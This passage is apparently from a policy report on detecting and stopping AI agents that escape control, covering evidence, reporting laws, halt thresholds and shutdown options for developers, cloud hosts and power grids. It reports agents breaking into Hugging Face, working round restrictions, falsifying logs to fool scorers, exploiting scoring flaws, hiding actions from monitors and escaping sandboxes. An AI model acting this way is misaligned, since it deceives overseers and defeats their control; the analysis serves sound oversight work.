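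Different parties hold different parts of the evidence. The victim sees what an agent does to the victim's systems. A cloud host can see which customer rents a machine, how much computing power the customer uses and where the machine's traffic goes, but often can't tell what the customer's program is for. A provider that serves its own model can connect an agent's requests to a customer account, and a deployer can record which tools the agent used.

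In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) asked what people without access to company records could detect. Drawing on interviews with 14 specialists, they list twelve traces, including conversations that users publish, leaked keys and unexpected connections between computers. They have most confidence in watching traffic to the few cloud providers that run the most capable models. This could reveal an agent that runs on one company's server and calls another company's model. It would probably have missed the Hugging Face attackers, because OpenAI was running both the agents and the models. Watching for unexpected outside connections would have suited that case better, but Bollinger and colleagues consider this hard without a regulator's access to private data.

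They conclude that loss of control cannot be detected from open sources in real time or with high confidence. Cloud companies and model providers have much better records, but they are mostly not the ones looking for this danger. Outsiders can see the least when an agent runs entirely on its owner's machines, as in the Brown University case.

Logs can also be wrong. METR found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, by making the record show one command while another ran. All the examples it found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer rather than people. METR could not rule out having missed more sophisticated falsification, partly because it relied on AI agents to read most of the material. Records that the agent cannot reach, such as those of a network company or the victim, are therefore better for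 tracing.

Several researchers have proposed that AI agents carry identifiers. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues discuss labels that would identify an agent as an AI system to anyone dealing with it and could link to information such as who deployed it. A breached organisation could then look up whom to call. To prevent one agent from posing as another, the label would need a cryptographic signature, which other computers can check and an impostor can't easily forge.

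Identifiers would help most with agents that stay within their permitted channels. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used exposed credentials and sent traffic through other people's machines, which would probably have removed any label OpenAI attached. If most legitimate agents carried labels, a service could be more suspicious of unlabelled automated traffic, but it would still not know where that traffic came from.

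An owner may not have a full list of its own copies of a model. OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work using the family of research models behind the attack. It then found one more version, which it shut down on 29 July.

### What developers must report

If developers had to report incidents quickly, a victim would depend less on luck. The European Union, California and New York have all written such duties into law, but the deadlines and definitions differ.

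| Law | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The provider to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces product rules | 15 days after becoming aware, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
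| California's SB 53 | The developer of a frontier model to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer of a frontier model to a new state office | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

In the two EU rows, models with systemic risk are the most capable general-purpose models. High-risk systems are those used for sensitive purposes listed in the Act, such as hiring, or built into regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, and the reporting duty for these systems has little practical effect until those rules apply. For the general-purpose models, the EU's voluntary code of practice defines "without undue delay" more precisely. Signatories have two days to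 report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, for example, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

The length of a reporting deadline matters less than when it begins. It generally begins when the developer learns of the incident, so a developer that fails to notice an incident has nothing to report. OpenAI made the Hugging Face connection on 20 July and announced it the next day. That was faster than any of the deadlines require when there is no imminent danger to life, but the attack had ended a week earlier.

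Definitions also exclude many incidents. SB 53 covers deaths and injuries from loss of control or stolen weights, and harm from catastrophic risks. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so only the deception provision could plausibly apply. Even that is debatable, because the agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer and the law excludes tests designed to elicit deception. The EU Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. That seems to exclude the unreleased model that led the attack, though GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale.

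None of these duties requires a developer to warn the organisation its agent has broken into. A report to California or New York would not necessarily have reached the Australian government either. SB 53 requires California's emergency office to accept reports from the public, so a breached hospital could report there, but the office would still have to connect that report with others and find the developer. Perez points out that US state AI laws impose duties to report, assess or disclose but give nobody the power to interrupt a system.

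### When the evidence is enough

Once someone has evidence, they have to decide whether it justifies a halt. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *L* the harm that a halt would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of a needless halt. Halting is worthwhile when

p · L > (1 − p) · C, or equivalently p > C / (C + L)

If the preventable harm is 100 times the loss from a needless halt, a probability of about 1% is enough to justify halting. But if the company deciding bears only 5% of the harm and outsiders bear the rest, its own threshold rises to about 17%. An alarm with a 10% chance of being real would then justify a halt for everyone as a group, but not for the company. A company may therefore wait too long even when it reads the evidence correctly.

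The same reasoning limits how long to investigate before acting. Suppose a needless halt costs $20,000, a real attack does $100,000 of damage an hour and the alarm has a 10% chance of being real. Halting at once has an expected cost of $18,000 in unnecessary disruption, while each hour of waiting has an expected cost of $10,000 in damage. Even an investigation that was certain to settle the matter would be worth waiting for only if it took less than 1 hour and 48 minutes.

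Responders can often pause a system while they investigate. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders were dealing with an internal test that had no customers, so a pause would mainly have delayed research. This makes the decision to continue hard to defend in hindsight. But OpenAI had told these agents to attack software, so an alert about attack-like behaviour could look normal.

A fixed threshold can deal with that difficulty if it is triggered by crossing a boundary rather than by suspicious behaviour in general. An attempted break-in means little during a hacking test, but an internet connection from a test that should have none is a clear breach. If OpenAI had automatically stopped any run that made such a connection, it might have halted some of the agents on 8 July, three days before the break-in. The rule would work only if the agents could not hide the connection from the monitoring program.

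Judging each case separately allows for harms that nobody foresaw and avoids stopping a useful system over a trivial breach. But it takes time, and the person on duty may lack the relevant facts or the authority to act on them. OpenAI now plans to combine case-by-case judgement with preset responses. It is defining severity levels, each with a set response, for events such as attempts to cross a boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents. It also plans to decide who may pause an activity and who may approve a restart. Its later pauses in training followed further incidents.

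Whether the threshold should be automatic may depend on the kind of danger. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates accidental loss of control, such as several systems interacting faster than people can follow, from adversarial loss of control, where a system deliberately works against its overseers. He recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents, like the rules that suspend trading when a stock market falls sharply. For an adversarial system he favours escalating steps, with people authorising each one, because the system will adapt to every step.

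The events of July do not fit neatly into either category, because the coordination emerged by accident but the agents then worked round new restrictions. Gruetzemacher developed his categories for far larger catastrophes, and he acknowledges that some cases overlap. But this ambiguity would be a bigger problem in a catastrophe, because a responder might have to choose between the two approaches before knowing what the system was trying to do. An automatic pause, followed by a human decision on whether to go further, would let the responder act before settling that question.

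Gruetzemacher sets aside detection and verification, arguing that a response should work even when both are unreliable. This argument holds for a circuit breaker that trips on a simple measurement, but not for a halt that depends on finding the right company. RAND's 2025 report on preparing for loss-of-control emergencies, by Elika Somani and colleagues, puts more weight on organisational readiness and coordination among the parties. The July case supports that emphasis, because OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm in June but people mishandled it.

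Governments face a similar choice. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls it an "evidence dilemma", because acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. The report is discussing policy in general, but a brief halt is usually easier to reverse than a law, so it should need less evidence, unless people depend on the system for something like medical care.

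A developer and a government may also reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, as they did over the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026. In the formula above, a government that counts harm to the whole public will have a lower threshold than a company that counts mainly its own losses. The government may also give too little weight to the customers who lose a service. More evidence can settle a dispute about *p*, but two sides that agree on *p* can still disagree about *C* and *L*. Someone then needs the authority to decide, preferably with a duty to give reasons that others can challenge.

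When the facts are disputed, the government needs a way to check them. Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence on which a halt depends. According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough investigation would require the ability to run the models involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the means to search training data. In its own inquiry, METR could not query the research model that led the attack because OpenAI had blocked access to it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the model either.

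## What developers and deployers can stop

A developer that serves its own model can restrict it in many ways, most of them much milder than switching it off. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gave an early account of these options, drawing on how cybersecurity teams respond to break-ins. The paper calls any restriction that a developer puts on a model after releasing it a "deployment correction".

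### From one account to the whole model

The mildest correction is to block an account. This works when the developer can identify the customer causing the harm. It works less well when the customer is a software company with thousands of its own users, because the developer may see only the company's account. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Perez reports that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

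A developer can also cut off everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that rejects this option because attackers skilled enough to get past the model's filters could also break into the approved accounts.

The next step is to limit how much anyone can use the model, for example by capping prompts per hour or the number of applications built on it. This reduces harm that depends on volume, such as mass-produced misinformation. It does little when a single answer, such as the design of a pathogen, is enough to cause harm. For those cases, O'Brien and colleagues suggest filtering the model's output.

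Filtering can remove a capability while leaving the rest of the model in use. A developer can also stop the model from browsing the web or calling other programs, which makes an agent more like a chatbot. Retraining the model to drop a dangerous skill takes longer, and common training methods make the model less likely to use the skill without erasing it.

Fable 5 already had a restriction of this kind when it went on sale. It was the same model as Mythos 5, but classifiers (programs that sort requests) sent questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. The government acted after someone demonstrated a way around the classifiers. Anthropic trained another classifier to block that method and restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, ending a 19-day withdrawal.

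Developers can return to an earlier model without cutting off customers. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because the update made the model flatter users. Going back helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault. When that is unclear, O'Brien and colleagues advise withdrawing the earlier versions too.

Withdrawing the model from the market comes near the end of their list, followed by cutting power to the machines, destroying the model, and forbidding its return until an independent reviewer approves. They use another invented case to describe who might give the order. In the middle of the night, a model starts hijacking requests meant for other copies of itself. An automatic limit on bad responses cuts off most users, and the head of the security team then shuts the model down while the chief executive is asleep, as the company's plan allows.

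### When somebody else runs the model

O'Brien and colleagues limit their proposals to models where the developer, or another company upstream of the user, still controls access. They consider the restrictions largely unenforceable for models with published weights. In intermediate cases, a developer may have a contract with whoever runs the model but be unable to shut it down directly.

| How users get the model | Who runs it | What the developer can do |
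|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer | Use every measure described above |
| A cloud company's platform | The cloud company | Ask or require the cloud company to restrict or withdraw it |
| A private or government installation | The customer, or the customer's host | Withhold new versions and support, or end the licence |
| Published weights | Anyone who downloads them | Change its own copies only |

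Amazon states in its documentation for Bedrock, its platform for renting access to models, that the models' developers cannot enter the accounts where the models run or read customers' prompts. This protects customers' secrets, but it also means a developer might be unable to see misuse on Bedrock, or to stop it without Amazon's help. The developer therefore needs to arrange with Amazon beforehand how to stop misuse. O'Brien and colleagues recommend keeping a record of every party that has access to a model, every party that holds a full copy, and every place where it runs.

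Developers have even less power to stop a model that runs on a private installation, as a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department showed in 2026. The department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to lift its bans on using its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued, and government lawyers argued that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour before or during military operations the company disapproved of.

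Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, denied in a court declaration in March that the company could alter or disable a model the military was using. He said that Anthropic had no back door or remote kill switch, and that its staff could not log into the military's systems. He added that an update would need approval from the government and its cloud provider, and that Anthropic could not read what military users typed.

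Anthropic had an interest in looking harmless to a customer that feared sabotage, and the department needed to show a danger that justified the label. But their claims conflict less than they seem to. Ramasamy was describing what Anthropic could do to a copy already deployed, while the government was also worried about changes made before deployment. The department can refuse an update, but testing may not show how the new version will behave in every operation.

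If Ramasamy's account is right, Anthropic could not halt a Claude agent that went out of control on a military network. It would probably learn of the problem from the department and could then only give advice, so the department or its cloud provider would have to stop the agent. Governments are reassured when a supplier cannot switch off their model, but this also means the supplier cannot act as a backup.

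### What the deployer can disconnect

A deployer that runs its own agent can cut off the agent's access to its accounts and tools without understanding the model. But many companies now buy AI as part of a service that another firm runs. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Nikki Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, says large companies don't always know when a supplier has turned on AI functions in software they already use. She says some customers are asking for the contractual right to have a supplier's AI stopped, because they cannot shut down machines they do not have.

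Duffus and May (2026), in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?*, point out that a bank's AI supplier often has the power to notice a fault, take the system offline and report it, while the bank has to answer to regulators. A bank may name an executive responsible for stopping a model, but that executive has no real authority if the contract with the supplier didn't give the bank that authority.

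Suppose a bank uses a supplier's AI to contact borrowers who are behind on their loans. The bank can stop sending new names, but the supplier can keep calling the borrowers whose names it already has. The bank may also learn of problems late, because borrowers complain to the supplier. Duffus and May recommend contracts that require suppliers to report incidents promptly, pass on complaints that suggest a fault in the AI, and tell the bank when the model changes.

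Wolters Kluwer, where Duffus and May work, surveyed 230 US banking professionals. About 72% named either reporting AI failures to regulators or model shutdown procedures as the area where they felt least prepared. The company sells compliance services to banks, so it benefits if banks feel unprepared. Respondents also rated their own preparedness, and those who felt prepared may work at banks that have never tried a shutdown.

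Buyers cannot always find out what stop features an agent has. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which Leon Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, covers 30 widely used agents. They found no documented way to stop four of them, even though these four act on their own. For some business platforms, the only documented options were to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. An agent may have an undocumented stop feature, but an employee who has to stop it in a hurry needs instructions. EU law will also require deployers of high-risk systems to suspend use when they have reason to think a system is dangerous, so they will need a way to do it.

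A deployer can also suffer from a halt it did not order. If the developer withdraws a model, every product that depends on it may fail at once. O'Brien and colleagues want developers and customers to agree on a substitute in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. Duffus and May similarly argue that a bank's managers may refuse to switch off a failing model if important work would stop with it, in which case the kill switch "exists only on paper."

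The deployer wants the contract to require warning before the developer stops the service, while the developer wants to be free to stop it at once. Because advance warning may be impossible in an emergency, a tested substitute for the service protects the deployer better than a long notice period. Having a substitute also makes the deployer more willing to order a halt itself.

### Halts that developers imposed on themselves

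Developers stopped or limited their own work several times in 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it halted |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Reversed part of the training of Mythos Preview after finding that the model exploited flaws in its scoring |
| April | Anthropic | Froze its production environments for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error |
| August | OpenAI | Paused internal work on Astra, then an unreleased model, that did not meet tighter security controls, and paused some training of its most advanced models |
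| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Paused training, evaluation and tool-using inference (running a trained model) for its most capable models |
| Autumn | OpenAI | Held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

According to Perez, Anthropic disclosed its February and April halts only on 31 August. OpenAI was quicker to announce its August measures. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also moved resources to safety work. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI said it acted because of the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might have reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber danger in its safety framework. The halt on Astra was partial, as OpenAI moved the model to isolated test environments and development continued.

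The September pause followed another escape, in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. On 23 October OpenAI announced that it had resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that internal inference resumed the same day.

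OpenAI used the 11 days to have teams of agents test its own defences. The agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses the agents had used and restricted network access further before resuming. The results justify the pause fairly well, because the agents found routes that a model in training might have found by itself.

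These five halts show that a developer will interrupt expensive work without a government order. They are weaker evidence of how it would treat a popular product, because they affected only research, internal use or models awaiting release, and took no working service away from paying customers. Anthropic did take one away when it withdrew Fable 5, but it did so because the government had ordered it to.

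### A stop system for research

In November 2026 OpenAI announced a central system for stopping its research work. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. The system is connected to all research work that runs a model, including training and evaluation.

In *Stopped in 35 secs*, Raj (2026) describes how Control Room gives each research job an identity number. The job sends this number with every request for model output to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if a monitor or a researcher has ended the job. A rejection can take up to 35 seconds because the engine stores permissions briefly to handle the large number of requests.

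OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because researchers constantly write and change the code for individual jobs, and a shutdown there does not depend on that code. If Control Room fails, the engines refuse every request, which is reasonable for research but would be riskier for a public service. Control Room does not cover OpenAI's public services. The company says that these run on more centralised systems and that it can already take those models down.

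The 35 seconds start only after a person or monitoring program decides to act, so a faster switch would not have shortened the time OpenAI took to decide in July. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the research program may keep running after it loses access to the model. OpenAI has not published independent test results or said how often it has used the system.

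Control Room also depends on monitors that detect trouble. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

### Whether safety frameworks provide for a halt

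The leading developers publish safety frameworks describing what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Perez read the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and found nothing about halting a model that is already running.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers three situations, defined by what competitors are doing, and commits the company to delay development and deployment as needed in two of them. Google DeepMind responds to unacceptable risk by withholding a model before deployment. OpenAI commits to halt further development of a model that reaches the Critical level until the company has specified strong enough safeguards.

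Perez concludes that no frontier developer's framework provides for halting a running model. His survey doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because it left out xAI. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI committed to temporarily shutting a system down completely if letting it run would materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a catastrophe. Perez did examine Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, a general policy from 2022. It requires product teams to describe how they would return to an earlier version and how long it would take. If a system proves unfit for a purpose, they must stop promoting it for that purpose, fix the problem or discontinue the system. Perez discounts the provision for discontinuing a system because a team can choose one of the other options instead.

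Anthropic once made the kind of commitment Perez was looking for. In the version of its policy that took effect in October 2024, it promised to replace a deployed model with a less capable one if it could not otherwise reduce the danger enough. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also signed the EU's code of practice. Signatories agree to restrict, withdraw or recall a model when its systemic risks are unacceptable, although each company judges for itself whether they are.

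The narrower finding about the three current frameworks matters because OpenAI's practice now goes further than its framework. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, OpenAI argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and said it was preparing a framework to codify such practices. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external uses and requiring a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. A company can abandon a practice more quietly than a published commitment, and outsiders cannot say that a developer has broken its own rule for halting a product if it never published one.

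### The commercial cost of stopping

Shutting down a model can break customers' products and send the customers to a competitor. O'Brien and colleagues expect developers to become less willing to shut down a model as more businesses depend on it. Microsoft took Tay offline after 16 hours, and Meta took Galactica, a model for scientific writing, offline after three days. Neither had been available long enough for many customers to build on it.

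A developer that halts its model alone may also achieve little. If a rival's model has the same weakness, people misusing the halted model can switch to the rival's. Anthropic made a similar argument against the Fable 5 order, saying that other public models had comparable abilities and that nobody had shown any harm. A company that wants to keep selling has an interest in making this argument, but it may still be correct. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that the developer warn its competitors so that they can decide whether to restrict their models too.

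OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow its releases. It has accepted that delay for GPT-6.1 Astra, but a company may find it easier to forgo future sales than to cut off paying customers.

Contracts can make a halt cheaper for the developer. Many suppliers guarantee that their service will be available for a minimum share of the time, and compensate customers if it is not. O'Brien and colleagues recommend exceptions for emergency halts, so that a developer is not under pressure to restore a dangerous model. Suppose a needless halt would cost a developer $1 million, including $600,000 in compensation, and a real attack would cost it $20 million. Under the threshold used earlier, *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*), the developer should halt when the chance of a real attack exceeds 4.8%. If the contract excuses the compensation, the threshold falls to 2%.

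If the exception covers only emergencies that turn out to be real, the developer still owes the full $600,000 after a false alarm, and its threshold for halting stays at 4.8%. To make the developer act sooner, the contract has to excuse good-faith halts that prove unnecessary.

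## What cloud hosts, network operators and power companies can stop

The companies that supply a system's machines, connections and electricity can sometimes stop it without the developer's help. In the Brown University case, they are the last resort, after the firm and the developer.

Cloud hosts usually have more precise control than network operators or power companies. A host can stop a single virtual machine (a share of a physical computer that works like a separate one), revoke the keys it issued for its own services, or suspend the customer's whole account. Suspending the account also prevents the customer's software from automatically starting a replacement machine there. But suspension does not cancel logins at other companies, and the agent may have opened an account with a second host.

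The landlord of a colocation data centre has cruder tools, because the tenant often owns the servers and has the only logins. The landlord can unplug cables or switch off racks but cannot single out one program. Switching off one server may not stop a system, since the strongest AI systems run across many computers, according to Axios. A copy of a model spread over four servers will normally fail if it loses one of them, but any other copies will keep running.

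*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that hosts should have legal duties to help regulate AI. Hosts would protect models from theft, keep records of who uses how much computing power, verify what customers tell regulators, and cut off customers who break the rules. One of the paper's examples is disabling an AI system that spreads like a computer worm. The paper compares hosts to airlines, which must check passengers' identities and refuse to board some, and to banks, which must help block illicit payments.

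The comparison is weaker for the largest cloud companies, because many of them develop models themselves or have close partnerships with developers. If Google declined to halt one of its own models as the developer, it would be very unlikely to halt it as the host. Heim and colleagues want the duties to cover companies that supply computing power to themselves, but a company that hosts its own model is still not a separate party that could halt it independently of the developer.

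### What a host knows about its customers' programs

Heim and colleagues think a host's billing records and basic data on hardware use are probably enough to tell whether a large job is training a model or running one. Without the customer's code and data, the host cannot tell what data a model was trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues hope confidential computing will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

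Knowing that a customer is running a model helps a host only a little in a halt, because the licensed agent and an ordinary customer-service chatbot could use the processors in much the same way. The host might notice strange outgoing connections, but a firm that sells cyber operations makes such connections in its normal work. A host will therefore usually need a victim or an investigator to tell it which customer to stop.

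A single agent also costs far less to run than the jobs Heim and colleagues have in mind, which cost customers tens of millions of dollars or more.

### Why a running model is hard to find

By the usual approximation, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter (one of the numbers in the weights) for each token, or piece of a word, in the training text. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it produces. For a model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens:

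Training: 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations

Producing a million tokens: 2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁶ = 2 × 10¹⁷ operations

Training takes 30 million times as much work. A server with eight AI chips might perform 3 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so it would need about 63 years to finish training. To finish in three months, a developer would have to link about 250 such servers.

But one of those servers can run the finished model. At one byte per parameter, the weights need 100 gigabytes of memory, and the server's eight chips have 80 gigabytes each, or 640 in total. The server draws roughly 10 kilowatts, which a utility could not distinguish from the rest of the consumption of a data centre that uses thousands of times as much.

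A popular chatbot needs many of these servers, and its developer has no reason to hide them. Copies that serve one firm, or only the agent itself, are the hard ones to find.

### Customer identification since 2024

Shortly before Heim and colleagues wrote, the US Commerce Department proposed making cloud companies identify their foreign customers. The January 2024 proposal, described in Mondaq's *Cloud Services Compliance*, would have required US providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of these customers and of anyone owning at least 25% of a customer company. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models capable of helping with cyberattacks.

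The department does not appear to have issued a final version. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal. California's governor had already vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed similar checks on operators of large computing clusters.

In November 2026 the department issued new export rules that require suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to some data centres, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The requirement applies if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. If a data centre refuses to identify its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use.

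US export controls may require data centres to learn about their customers' customers, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle them to that information. Some overseas data centres have 90 days to get a licence for services they already provide. If refused, they would have to stop providing those services, so the controls can be a way to halt an AI system, although their purpose is to keep computing power from foreign rivals.

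The threshold is too high to cover a system as small as the licensed agent. One of Nvidia's H100 chips scores about 16,000 on the department's measure, so it would take roughly 750 of them to reach the threshold. The eight-chip server described above reaches about 1% of it.

The rule may also be open to legal challenge. The department said in 2009, and again in 2014, that export controls do not cover renting out computing capacity, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the department had backed a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed legislation to do so.

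Even the broader 2024 proposal would have changed little in the Brown case. With identification, the host would have known whom to call, but the firm would have replied that it had found nothing wrong in its logs.

### What privacy law and contracts allow

The US Stored Communications Act forbids cloud companies to give the government a customer's email address or payment details without a subpoena or other legal process, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology's statement *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required them to hand over such details without legal process. The Center also warned that collecting and keeping so much data might breach the EU's data protection law.

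These limits slow tracing an AI system more than stopping it, because the Stored Communications Act governs what a host discloses and does not prevent it from suspending a customer. The Act also lets a host disclose information to the government if it believes in good faith that an emergency threatens death or serious injury. An attack on a hospital's systems might qualify, but bogus consulting fees would not.

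A host's right to suspend a customer depends mostly on the contract. Large cloud companies' standard terms generally let them suspend a customer who endangers other people's security. A colocation lease may give the landlord less freedom to do this, for example by requiring notice before disconnection. If a hospital complains about a tenant whose logs show nothing wrong, the landlord could face a lawsuit for disconnecting the tenant. A clause permitting disconnection on good-faith suspicion would reduce that risk. Developers can put similar emergency exceptions in their own contracts.

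### Closing every network path

If the host will not act, an authority could try to cut the site's network connections from outside. A large data centre may have connections through several transit providers, an internet exchange and private links to other companies. Colgan and colleagues stress that the authority would have to close all of them. If a site has eight connections and the authority has an independent 95% chance of closing each one, its chance of closing all eight is only 66%. The tenant may also have a mobile or satellite link that nobody has recorded.

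The landlord could get the same result by unplugging the cables from the firm's racks, so disconnection from outside is mainly useful when the landlord is unwilling or unreachable. In those cases, the authority is also least likely to have a full list of the connections.

An agent that runs its own copy of a model can keep working inside a building that has been cut off from the network, and it can resume its attacks once someone reconnects it. But it cannot copy itself elsewhere in the meantime, which is a good reason to cut the network before the power.

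Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers much more drastic measures, including shutting down the internet worldwide and setting off an electromagnetic pulse at high altitude. He considers them for an AI that has spread around the world and threatens a catastrophe, and neither measure would make sense against an agent running on rented servers in one data centre.

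### Why cutting the power might fail

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a data centre's power fast enough to stop a dangerous AI system. They identify five reasons a shutdown order could fail, including the difficulty of finding the agent's machines, backup power at the site, and uncertainty about the law and the institutions that would carry out the order.

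According to Heatmap, part of the legal problem is that grid law was not written for cases where a program running in one building could harm people thousands of miles away and require an immediate response. Utilities can usually cut off a customer whose wiring is dangerous, but the wiring in the Brown case is safe.

Federal emergency powers over electricity mostly serve to keep it flowing. The Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department order companies to generate and deliver power in an emergency. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how the Trump administration has used powers meant for wartime and sudden emergencies to stop utilities from closing old coal plants. Klass and Owen see this as a sharp break with earlier administrations. A government prepared to read its powers so broadly might also try to use them to disconnect a data centre. But the utility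 might well ask a court whether it had to obey, and the delay would prevent a quick shutdown.

Colgan and colleagues therefore think a court order is the realistic way to get a shutdown if the companies refuse to act. Heatmap points out that the agent might have copied itself elsewhere by the time the court ruled.

In July 2026 the US Energy Department told East Coast data centres to switch to their backup generators during a heatwave, to leave more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). This suggests that officials can quickly take data centres off the grid when the grid needs relief, but the measure assumed that the computers would keep running.

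Backup power is the harder obstacle, because it can keep data centres running after they lose their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which this happened, and two incidents in Virginia fit that description. According to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in alchristie's *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, about 70 data centres left the grid in July 2024 when a high-voltage line failed, and about 40 did so in February 2025 after a similar fault. Many data centres switch to backup power automatically when they detect a disturbance on the grid.

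Cutting the grid supply would thus start the generators. To stop the computers, an authority would also have to disable the generators and batteries, which are on the operator's property, or prevent fuel deliveries and wait until the tanks ran dry, which could take a day or more. A cooperative operator can switch off the agent's machines itself, so grid disconnection is needed only when the operator refuses, and in that case it is not enough. A new law clearly empowering officials to disconnect the site would not solve this, so Colgan and colleagues seem right to call grid disconnection a weak backstop at best.

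Some future data centres will have no grid supply to cut. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) cites a report that Amazon is developing a 7.6-gigawatt gas-powered site in West Texas that would run entirely off the grid. Microsoft and Chevron are developing another, of about 2 gigawatts. To cut the power to such a site, an authority would have to deal with its operator or gas supplier.

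Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to US authority over sites in the United States, and to agents that cannot quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. They say some agents seem able to move to almost any device. This is plausible for an agent that calls a model hosted elsewhere, and cutting power to one building would hardly affect such an agent. An agent that depends on its own fine-tuned weights, as in the Brown case, can move to fewer devices.

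Colgan and colleagues also criticize current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. Backup power supports their criticism, because settling who may order a shutdown would not prevent the generators from starting.

### Chips that stop without a licence

Every halt described so far requires somebody to act. Several researchers have proposed AI chips that would stop by default unless someone kept renewing their licences. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), by James Petrie, sets out a design that would work as follows:

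1. A regulator issues a small file that names one chip, gives the licence a number and states how many clock cycles (the ticks that pace a processor) the chip may run. The regulator signs the file cryptographically.
2. When the chip starts up or uses up its allowance, it looks in its memory for another licence.
3. The chip checks the signature and makes sure that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, so that nobody can use the same licence twice.
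4. It records the number and runs until it has counted the permitted cycles. Then it halts, unless it has another valid licence.

A chip that runs at 1.5 billion cycles a second would need an allowance of about 900 trillion cycles to run for a week. Petrie wanted a system that could be ready within a year, ideally through a software update to chips already sold.

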